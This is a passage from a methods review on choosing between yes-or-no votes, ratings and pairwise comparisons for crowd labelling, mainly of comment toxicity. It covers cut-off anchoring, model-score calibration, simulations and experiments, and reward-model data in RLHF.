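The researcher can also set the cut-off without asking the crowd any yes-or-no questions. Suppose policy experts agree that five comments are only just toxic enough to remove. The researcher adds these to the comparisons and labels as toxic every comment that scores above their average. If each reference comment's score is typically off by 0.2, the average of five is off by about 0.09.

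This assumes that the crowd reads the reference comments the same way the experts do. If the experts chose five sarcastic comments and most of the crowd missed the sarcasm, the cut-off would be too low. Reference comments with varied features are safer.

References known only to be toxic or harmless narrow the range for the cut-off but don't determine its exact value. If the highest-scoring harmless reference scores 1.1 and the lowest-scoring toxic one scores 1.5, about 69 of the 1,000 comments fall between them.

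Narimanzadeh and colleagues suggest a version of this for tracking toxicity over time. To compare tweets about climate change with ordinary tweets from the same month, a researcher would first score each group separately. They would then take the five ordinary tweets closest to their group's average and use binary search to find where each belongs in the climate ranking. Raters compare the ordinary tweet with the middle climate tweet, then with the middle tweet of the upper or lower half, and so on. In a ranking of 1,000 tweets, this takes about 10 steps. A yes then means "more toxic than an ordinary tweet that month", so the share of yeses can rise or fall from month to month. One wrong answer can send the search into the wrong half, so each step needs more than one rater.

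Researchers who study picture quality routinely use reference items. *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026), which deals with images that also record the direction of the light, adds an explicit reference item to its comparison data to anchor the scale. An undamaged original is a natural reference for picture quality, but someone has to choose the reference for toxicity, because no comment is naturally "exactly toxic enough".

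### Collecting both kinds of answer

Mixed designs collect ratings or votes alongside the comparisons and fit one model to everything. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score, θ₀, the model has to estimate. For yes-or-no votes, with a suitable choice of units, this gives:

P(yes to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − θ₀)))

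This is the Bradley–Terry formula with θ₀ in place of the second item's score. A comment exactly at θ₀ gets a yes half the time, so θ₀ can serve as the cut-off.

The model has a single θ₀ for everyone, so it treats differences between raters' thresholds as noise. It also initially assumes that θ₀ and the scores are all probably near zero. In the basic version, which ignores the items' features, the estimate of θ₀ without any votes is exactly zero, and so is the average score, which puts the cut-off at the collection's average, as in the failed example. If the initial assumption is strong, a few votes will move the cut-off only part of the way.

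Fageot and colleagues find that, for a fixed budget, collecting both kinds of answer can beat collecting either alone when the order of the top items matters most and the researcher directs comparisons towards them. Goldberger and Rudi's method similarly tends to use votes early, to separate good items from bad, and comparisons later, to order the leading candidates.

The method picks the best k items, such as 10 job applicants out of 200. Since k is fixed in advance, it needs no cut-off, and it was deliberately designed not to reward learning about the items' average level. A researcher who needs yes-or-no labels and doesn't know how many items are positive needs to learn about that level. Used unchanged, the method could collect too few votes to place the cut-off.

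Ratings don't have to cover every item. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), a dataset for judging the quality of compressed video, combines comparisons with ratings for only part of the dataset. The resulting scores correlated highly with the comparison scores across the whole dataset. But a high correlation can't show where to set the cut-off, because adding a point to every score would leave the correlation unchanged.

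*Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* saves effort on comparisons by using ratings to set the overall scale and direct comparisons to resolve the ties that the ratings leave between images. For yes-or-no labels, the most useful comparisons would be between items near the cut-off.

### Fifteen experts and 150 paintings

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* tests ratings and pairwise comparisons on the same people and items. Its dataset, PPAINT, contains 150 Chinese paintings, 50 each of flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. Each category had its own five experts, who judged the paintings on brush technique, colour, composition, mood and overall quality. Each expert first rated all 50 paintings in their category from 1 to 5. After a two-day break, they compared 612 of the category's 1,225 possible pairs, with ties allowed. This produced 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons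 across the three categories.

Kendall's W measures how well several people's rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings.

| | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Average rank correlation between two experts | 0.739 | 0.621 |
| Fleiss' kappa on the same pairs | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Total working time | 108 hours | 7 hours |

W was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. Part of this advantage probably arose because each expert compared each painting about 24 times but rated it only once. The kappa figures are a fairer test, because for these the researchers converted each expert's ratings into the choices they implied for the same 612 pairs. Comparisons still did better, though by less than one might hope given the difference in working time. The experts already knew the paintings when they began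 comparing them, which may also have helped.

The ratings show that differences in personal thresholds can be hard to remove. Before starting, the experts studied reference paintings that illustrated the score levels, and could look at them again at any time. Even so, their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of ratings at the extremes, 1 or 5, ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this variation could reflect real differences between the three sets of paintings.

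The researchers wanted to take the order of the paintings from the comparisons and the scale from the ratings. For each combination of category and quality, they chose as anchors three to six paintings, at levels 2, 3 and 4, on which the experts' ratings agreed closely. They then scored the comparisons with both Elo and Davidson's model, pulling the anchors towards their ratings each time, and converted the results to the five-point scale. They also repeated the scoring without the pull.

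| Scorings compared | Rank correlation | Average difference in score | Combinations with no significant difference in distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo and Davidson, both anchored | 0.995 | 0.157 | 15 of 15 |
| Elo and Davidson, neither anchored | 0.999 | 0.282 | 8 of 15 |
| Davidson, anchored and unanchored | 0.997 | 0.435 | 5 of 15 |

With anchors, the two methods gave nearly the same scores. Without them, the scores differed more, although the order of the paintings matched slightly better than with anchors. Anchoring moved the Davidson scores by 0.435 points on average but hardly changed the order (last row). A painting near a cut-off of 3 could therefore easily change its label even if no expert changed any comparison.

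Both anchored scoring methods used the same anchors, so their close match doesn't prove that the scale is right. If the experts all rated those few paintings too generously, both sets of scores would be too high.

A further experiment suggests that about 10 anchors are enough. The researchers had an AI model compare paintings, turned its choices into scores using different numbers of anchors to fix the scale, and trained the same model on those scores. Cutting the anchors from 10 to five left the trained model's rank correlation with the expert scores almost unchanged, at about 0.70, but its linear correlation fell from 0.695 to 0.565. Using 15 anchors was no better than using 10. Each figure comes from a single training run, so 10 is only a rough guide.

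### Taking the scale from a model

If nobody can supply reliable ratings, an AI model's scores might provide the scale. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*. Their method turns people's comparisons into a ranking, giving more weight to reliable raters, and then changes the model's scores as little as possible so that they don't contradict that ranking. If two neighbours in the ranking have scores in the wrong order, the method replaces both scores with their average, and repeats this until no contradictions remain.

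Suppose people rank five comments from A, the mildest, to E, the most toxic, and the cut-off on the model's scale is 3:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Labelled toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's scores | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | |
| After correction | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | D, E |
| Scores from a model that is 1 point too high | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | |
| After correction | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | B, C, D, E |

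The correction fixes the order in both cases but doesn't remove the extra point. If the model's scores are already in the right order, the method doesn't change them. In the example with 1,000 comments, a model that scores everything 0.3 too high would label 163 comments toxic instead of 100, for a precision of 61%, even with a perfect human ranking.

Xie and colleagues prove an upper limit on the method's error that includes a term for the model's bias:

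2‖ν‖² / n

Here ‖ν‖² is the sum of the squared biases of all n items. The paper's claim that the term containing ‖ν‖² shrinks as n grows is true only if this sum stays the same. If the model scores every item c too high, the sum is nc², so the term stays at 2c² however many items there are.

Their results fit this. In one test, 300 people judged 30 images by the number of dots, and a simple program counted the dots in damaged copies. Combining the two improved the order of the program's scores and reduced its average squared error from 11.75 to about 9.6. But the combined scores kept the program's scale, and a measure of the distance between their distribution and that of the true counts stayed at 2.53.

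The method helped more with the reading difficulty of 490 documents, cutting the model's squared error from 29.0 to about 8. Averaging neighbours probably removed many of the model's large random errors. But scores from people alone already had errors between 7.8 and 9.0, and with a plain Bradley–Terry ranking, they were slightly more accurate than the combined scores from people and the model.

A poor human ranking can also ruin good model scores. If the human ranking were the exact reverse of the model's, the averaging would give every item the same score and therefore the same label. In a test with deliberately reversed judgments, the results worsened gradually, then collapsed after about 500 reversals.

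Sachdeva and Boudol's nine language models all leaned towards yes on toxicity, so a shared bias in the model is a realistic worry there. A researcher who borrows a model's scale should still collect votes on about 20 comments near the proposed cut-off. If far more or far fewer than half of the votes are yes, the cut-off needs to move.

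## Choosing between votes and comparisons

A vote depends on the rater's personal threshold, which a comparison replaces with the rater's reading of a second comment. Which scheme is more reliable therefore depends mostly on whether raters differ more in their thresholds or in how they read comments.

### One vote or one comparison

Suppose the researcher has a reference comment exactly at the cut-off and wants to know whether another comment, which is in fact d above it, is toxic. A rater can vote on the comment or say whether it is more toxic than the reference. If the average threshold is also at the cut-off, the chances of a right answer are:

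vote: Φ(d / √(σ_p² + σ_t²))

comparison: Φ(d / √(2σ_p²))

The comparison is more reliable when 2σ_p² is less than σ_p² + σ_t², that is, when σ_t exceeds σ_p. Raters measure the comment against their own thresholds in a vote, which have a spread of σ_t, and against their own readings of the reference in this comparison, which have a spread of σ_p. The table shows the result for a comment 0.5 above the cut-off.

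| σ_p | σ_t | One vote is right | One comparison is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 76% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 67% | 76% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 67% | 64% |

The rule assumes that a rater's readings of the two comments are unrelated. If both comments are sarcastic, a rater who hears sarcasm as an insult will probably read both as harsher than most people do, and part of that difference cancels when the rater compares them. If the two deviations have correlation r, as in Thurstone's law, comparisons are better when σ_t exceeds σ_p√(1 − 2r), which is 0.63σ_p for r = 0.3. If r is above 0.5, comparisons are better even when everyone has the same threshold.

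Guessing has the opposite effect. If σ_p = 0.5 and raters have to guess when two comments seem less than 0.5 apart, the comparison in the first row is right only 71% of the time. Comparisons then do better than votes only if threshold diversity exceeds about 0.75, rather than 0.5.

Using several references is safer than using one, because a rater who misreads a single reference will make the same mistake in every comparison, much as a strict rater does in every vote.

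### When both comments are unknown

Most projects have no reference at the cut-off, and researchers often pair comments at random. Each comparison then gives information about two comments. With 1,000 comments, 3,000 votes provide three per comment, while 3,000 comparisons include each comment six times on average.

The difference between two readings has twice the variance of one reading, but each comparison involves two comments, so each comment gets twice as many answers, which makes up for that. If all comments were close in strength and each was compared with many others, the variance of a comment's estimated strength would be proportional to σ_p² with comparisons and to σ_p² + σ_t² with the same number of votes, so comparisons would never do worse.

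In practice, the researcher also has to estimate the opponents' strengths. With six opponents per comment, this adds about a quarter to the variance. Many random pairs are also too easy to be informative. If true strengths follow a standard bell curve and σ_p = 0.5, a random opponent gives only about 63% as much information about a middling comment as an equally strong opponent. Together, these losses roughly double the variance to 2σ_p², which puts the break-even point back at about σ_t = σ_p. Choosing pairs closer in strength would lower that point.

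### A simulation with 512 items

Narimanzadeh and colleagues tested voting and comparisons in a simulation with 512 items and 100 raters. For voting, three raters voted on each item, for a total of 1,536 votes, and the majority decided the label. For comparisons, raters compared random pairs, and items with Elo scores above zero were labelled yes. Threshold diversity, perception ambiguity and comparison ambiguity each had a standard setting of 0.5. The researchers changed one setting at a time and compared the two methods' F1 scores.

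| What they varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Threshold diversity | The more thresholds differed, the better comparisons did relative to votes |
| Perception ambiguity | No difference at equal numbers of tasks; with extra comparisons, a lead that grew with ambiguity |
| Comparison ambiguity | Comparisons improved up to about 0.8, then got worse |
| Share of raters answering at random | No difference at equal numbers of tasks; comparisons ahead when they got more tasks |
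| A feature that should not count | Smaller bias with comparisons on the items that had the feature |

The tie at equal numbers of tasks is about what the rough calculation predicts for σ_p = σ_t = 0.5.

Comparisons can improve when raters are less able to tell items apart. In the simulation, raters who can't order two items call them equal, and the tie pulls the two scores together, which helps when the items are close. At a comparison ambiguity of 0.5, about 25% of random pairs tie, and at 0.8 about 39% do. At 2, about 79% tie, so most answers no longer separate the items.

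The paper illustrates a comparison ambiguity of 2 with raters who could not tell an item at the 3rd percentile from one at the 97th. This overstates the problem, because those items are almost 3.8 standard deviations apart on a bell curve, while a gap of 2 separates roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles.

The benefit of ties also depends on the assumption that all raters need an equally large difference between two items before they name a winner, but Hui and Berberich's raters barely agreed on when to call a tie.

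### Do comparisons reduce bias?

In the simulation, half the items had an irrelevant feature that lowered their perceived strength by about 0.78 on average. Narimanzadeh and colleagues measured how far the labels of those items fell below the correct labels, and found a considerably smaller error with comparisons than with majority votes.

This advantage probably comes from the comparison method's cut-off, which is the collection's average perceived strength. If the half of the items that have the feature seem 0.78 weaker than they should, the cut-off falls by 0.39. Those items then lose only 0.39 relative to the cut-off, but the items without the feature gain 0.39. Votes don't have this effect, because the raters' thresholds stay where they were.

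| | Yes labels, items with the feature | Yes labels, items without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Majority of three votes | 24% | 50% | 26 points |
| Perfect comparison scores, cut-off at the average | 35% | 65% | 30 points |

By this calculation, comparisons halve the bias against items with the feature but add an equal bias in favour of the others, so the gap between the two groups is no smaller. If only 10% of items had the feature, the average would hardly move, and both methods would label about 24% of the items with the feature yes. A researcher worried about unfair treatment of a group should therefore measure errors on both groups and not expect comparisons to solve the problem.

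### More tasks, and a stronger rival

Much of the comparison method's lead in the simulation appears where it gets more tasks than voting. Narimanzadeh and colleagues defend the unequal numbers by arguing that voting scales poorly, since researchers usually stop at three votes per item, while the number of possible pairs keeps growing with the number of items. They regard equal numbers of tasks as the worst case for comparisons.

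But a researcher could also buy more votes. The pilot on Twitter conversations suggested that 1,000 conversations would need about 16,000 comparisons. If a vote costs the same as a comparison, that money would buy 16 votes on each conversation. Nobody collected votes on the Twitter conversations, so the pilot can't show which would have been the better purchase.

In one simulation, the researchers raised the number of votes per item and gave the comparison method the same number of tasks each time. Comparisons stayed ahead throughout, although their lead shrank slightly as the number of votes rose. This was the researchers' fairest test in terms of effort, but it used a threshold diversity of 1.0, twice the standard setting. If perception ambiguity was still 0.5, the rough calculation gives a variance proportional to 1.25 for votes and 0.5 for comparisons, so we should expect comparisons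 to win clearly. The result doesn't show that comparisons would also win if labellers had similar thresholds.

Majority voting is also a weak baseline when thresholds differ, because it doesn't correct for them. Each simulated rater casts about 15 votes, enough for a rough estimate of their threshold. If the researcher knew every threshold exactly, votes would have about a third less variance per task than random comparisons under the standard settings. Some of that advantage would be lost if the thresholds had to be estimated, so it isn't clear which method would do better. The model of Welinder and colleagues, which corrects votes for thresholds, would have been a natural baseline.

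Narimanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they varied the sources of disagreement separately and that real data might combine them in ways that affect the results. For example, a dataset with diverse thresholds, ambiguous comments and some careless raters could behave differently from any of their test cases.

### Comparing and scoring on Mechanical Turk

The simulation assumes that people read a comment equally well in both schemes, which experiments can test. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) describes seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each had 100 participants, randomly assigned either to give numeric answers or to say which of two quantities was larger. In one task, participants either estimated how much of a box a circle filled or picked the fuller of two boxes.

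To make the results comparable, the researchers converted each person's numbers into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error. The table uses the revised figures from Shah and colleagues' *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. For taglines and search results, which have no right answers, "error" means disagreement between participants.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
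|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was more accurate than scoring in six of the seven tasks, though often only slightly. In the 2014 version, the error from scoring city distances was 46%, but the revised figure is 20%.

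These differences can't come from some people giving higher numbers than others, because the researchers compared each person's numbers only with that person's other numbers. The extra errors must have arisen during scoring. Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one. If a researcher pooled numbers from scorers who differed in leniency, comparisons could have a larger advantage than the table shows.

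The comparison form took between 44% and 73% as long as the scoring form, but it probably asked for only about half as many answers, because it presented the same questions in pairs. This suggests that one comparison took about as long as one score. A yes-or-no vote may well be quicker than either.

Shah and colleagues then combined answers from five randomly chosen people in each group and repeated this 100 times. Kendall's tau measures how well the resulting order matches the true one, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match.

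| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Kendall's tau, comparing | Kendall's tau, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances between cities | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons gave a better order than votes in all three tasks. They also gave more accurate values for distances and notes, but the small difference for spelling mistakes could be due to chance.

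Shah and colleagues also proved that, with evenly spread measurements and enough data, the average squared error per item shrinks at the same rate under both schemes as the number of answers per item grows. The choice therefore depends on how noisy each kind of answer is and how widely the items vary, rather than on the size of the project. But the bounds on the error are too loose to settle ordinary cases. Under the bounds in the 2014 version, comparisons are certain to give a smaller error only if their noise is less than about a ninth of the noise in scores.

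The practical advice in Shah and colleagues' 2014 paper is more useful. They suggest collecting a few votes and a few comparisons on items with known answers, and estimating the noise in each. For toxicity, a researcher could choose 50 comments whose average perceived toxicity a large survey has already measured. One group of raters would vote on them, and another would compare them with reference comments at the cut-off. The researcher could then test the break-even rule without estimating σ_p and σ_t separately, and measure how long each kind of answer takes.

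### Difficult words and translations

*Comparative judgments are more consistent than binary classification for labelling word complexity* (Gooding, Kochmar and colleagues, 2019) compared yes-or-no labels of word difficulty with rankings from the same 30 people, all native English speakers aged 21 to 30 with graduate degrees. In 10 sentences, each rater clicked on the words that learners or weak readers would find complex. In another 10, they ranked selected words from least to most complex. Half the raters did the ranking first.

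| | Ranking | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Average time per sentence | 28.8 s | 38.7 s |

Krippendorff's alpha is another measure of agreement beyond chance. Agreement was higher for ranking by both measures, but the form of the answer was not the only difference between the two tasks. For the ranking task, the researchers had picked words that earlier raters had found clearly different in difficulty. From one sentence they took "politicizing" (marked as complex by 14 of 20 earlier raters), "warily" (marked by nine) and "trip" (marked by two). Raters in the yes-or-no task had to search the whole sentence and select at least three words, even if they found only one complex.

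Gooding and colleagues acknowledge that preselecting the words probably saved time and that they didn't control for differences between the two interfaces. The study shows that similar people agree well about the order of clearly different words. It would be stronger evidence for comparisons if raters had also given yes-or-no labels to the same preselected words.

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge translations in three ways. The translators marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or said which of two translations was better and whether it was much better. The same three people judged each translation in all three ways, and the researchers converted every result into a preference or a tie.

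| Krippendorff's alpha | One at a time | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing the better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Asking raters only to choose the better translation hardly improved agreement. This is unsurprising, because the systems were similar in quality and the conversion had already removed most of the effect of each rater's severity. Agreement for German improved more when raters marked errors with both translations in view. This also made them much more consistent in marking an error that appeared in both translations. For Chinese, consistency in the place, type and severity of such errors rose from 24% to 67%.

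Song and colleagues estimate that choosing the better of two translations, without marking errors, costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. All three methods in their study ranked the translation systems stably, so the cheapest is sensible for a researcher who needs only the ranking.

### Ratings and preference pairs in AI training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use people's judgments to train a reward model, which scores an AI system's outputs. They then train the system to produce outputs with high scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the choice between rankings and ratings as the largest decision in collecting the data. Comparisons suit reward models, which mainly have to put outputs in the right order and usually don't need a cut-off.

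In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the same professional raters compare 182,000 pairs of AI-generated videos on visual quality, motion quality and match with the requested content, and also rate each video from 1 to 5. The researchers trained one reward model on the comparisons and another on the ratings, using increasingly large parts of the data. Both models improved with more data, and the comparison model was more accurate at every data size.

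One explanation is that raters could often name the better of two videos they had rated the same. The test also favoured the comparison model somewhat, because the validation data consisted of pairs too.

Ties were again informative. A standard Bradley–Terry reward model gave clearly different scores to many pairs that raters had called equal. Liu and colleagues therefore used Rao and Kupper's version, set so that two equally good videos tie 67% of the time. The new model gave most tied pairs similar scores and still separated clear winners from losers.

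A coarse rating scale can make ratings look worse than they are. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), five AI evaluators judged 403 pairs of responses, only one of which used information about the user appropriately. The evaluators gave that response the higher score in 63.0% of pairs when they rated each response separately from 1 to 5, and picked it in 89.0% when they compared the two directly. But the separate scores tied in 35.9% of pairs and favoured the wrong response in only about 1%. Breaking the ties at random would make the scores right about 81% of the time, so most of the 26-point gap comes from counting ties as failures. Comparisons would still lead by about 8 points. The gap might be different for human raters.

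Researchers who favour ratings reasonably object that a comparison doesn't show how strongly a person prefers the chosen answer. If 60 people slightly prefer one answer and 40 strongly prefer the other, a count of choices favours the first. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports that models trained on both the strength and direction of preferences received better preference ratings than models trained on choices alone. A researcher can collect some of this information in a comparison by asking whether the chosen answer is "slightly" or "much" better.

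These strengths also help show which comparisons to trust. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons of AI answers three days later. They preferred the same answer again in 74% of cases where they had first found it much better, but in only 59% where they had found it slightly better. The second figure comes from 29 comparisons, so it is very uncertain. Still, it suggests that comparisons are ambiguous partly because people change their minds about close pairs.

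Ratings aren't stable either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that typical raters routinely gave scores 15 or more points apart to pairs of similar prompts and responses. Some of these gaps may reflect real differences between the items, which were similar but not identical.

*SoliReward* (2025) favours yes-or-no questions, arguing that comparing two videos of similar quality forces raters to break ties arbitrarily. It also cites earlier work in which checklists of yes-or-no questions reached about 89% agreement. Some of that agreement may be due to chance. If 90% of the answers on a checklist were no, raters answering at random in that proportion would agree 82% of the time. Still, specific questions, such as whether a hand has the right number of fingers, probably leave less room for personal thresholds than "Is this video good?"

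Developers can also combine the two kinds of answer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added preferences to existing ratings of the same AI responses, so developers could train both kinds of reward model on matched data. A model that combined the two approaches scored 94.1 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, and ranked first among more than 140 models in October 2024. The ranking doesn't show how much the combination helped, because the competing models also differed in other ways.

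Experts' separate scores may be good enough for ordering items. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.85 between experts' scores for single texts and Bradley–Terry scores from people's comparisons of the same texts. A researcher who already has such expert scores might gain little by paying for a full set of comparisons.

### A scale made of examples

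Some projects need to know which items an individual rater finds ambiguous, as well as how much raters disagree. Chen, Weld and Zhang (2021), in *Goldilocks*, designed a rating method for this. The rater sees a scale with five to seven already-rated items spread along it, and places a new item in two steps:

1. Move a marker up from the bottom until it reaches an item that seems equal to or stronger than the new one.
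2. Move another marker down from the top until it reaches an item that seems equal to or weaker than the new one.

The gap between the markers shows how precisely the rater can place the item. Two raters disagree if their ranges are narrow and far apart, but if the ranges are wide and overlap, both raters find the item hard to place.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on judgments of how toxic comments are, how filling food looks in photographs, and how old people are. Shared examples made raters more consistent with one another where they had no common understanding of the scale. The method costs more than collecting ratings or comparisons alone, but less than collecting both. The examples on the scale, like any others, can align raters' thresholds but not their readings.

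### From diagnosis to scheme

The table below assumes a pilot in which several raters label the same items and compare some of them. A small budget means about three tasks per item, and a large one means 10 or more. Estimating a rater's threshold takes at least roughly 20 items, many of them borderline.

"Cut-off" means whether the project needs yes-or-no labels with a fixed meaning. If it does, comparison scores need outside information to place the cut-off. "Experiment" means people's answers support the recommendation, though the answers seldom concern toxicity itself. "Derivation" means the recommendation follows from the threshold model and will fail if the model does.

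| Finding or aim | Items per rater | Budget | Cut-off | Labelling scheme and aggregation method | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detailed written rule produces high agreement | Any | Small | Yes | Votes; majority vote | Experiment |
| Mainly different thresholds | Under 20 | Small or large | No | Comparisons; Bradley–Terry or repeated Elo | Simulation; experiment for reward models |
| Mainly different thresholds | Under 20 | Large | Yes | Comparisons as above, plus votes from many raters on about 20 items near the cut-off | Simulation for the scores; derivation for the cut-off |
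| Mainly different thresholds | 20 or more, with shared items | Small or large | Yes | Votes; a threshold-correcting model with some known labels | Experiment, mostly on questions with right answers |
| Mainly different readings | Any | Small | Yes | Votes from new raters for each item; majority vote, with vote shares kept | Derivation; simulation shows a tie with comparisons |
| Mainly different readings | Any | Large | No | Comparisons, with more close pairs than random choice gives; Bradley–Terry | Simulation for extra comparisons; derivation for close pairs |
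| Raters can't order many pairs | Any | Small or large | Yes | Votes; majority vote | Simulation |
| Raters can't order many pairs | Any | Large | No | Comparisons with ties allowed; Davidson's model | Simulation for ties; experiment for reward models with a similar tie model |
| Ambiguity for each rater matters | Any | Large | No | Ranges on a scale of examples; keep each rater's range | Experiment |
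| The aim is the share of people who would say yes | A few | Large | No | Votes from a representative sample; vote share | Derivation |
| Most raters share an unwanted bias | Any | Any | Either | Revise the guidelines or the rater pool before choosing a scheme | Derivation |
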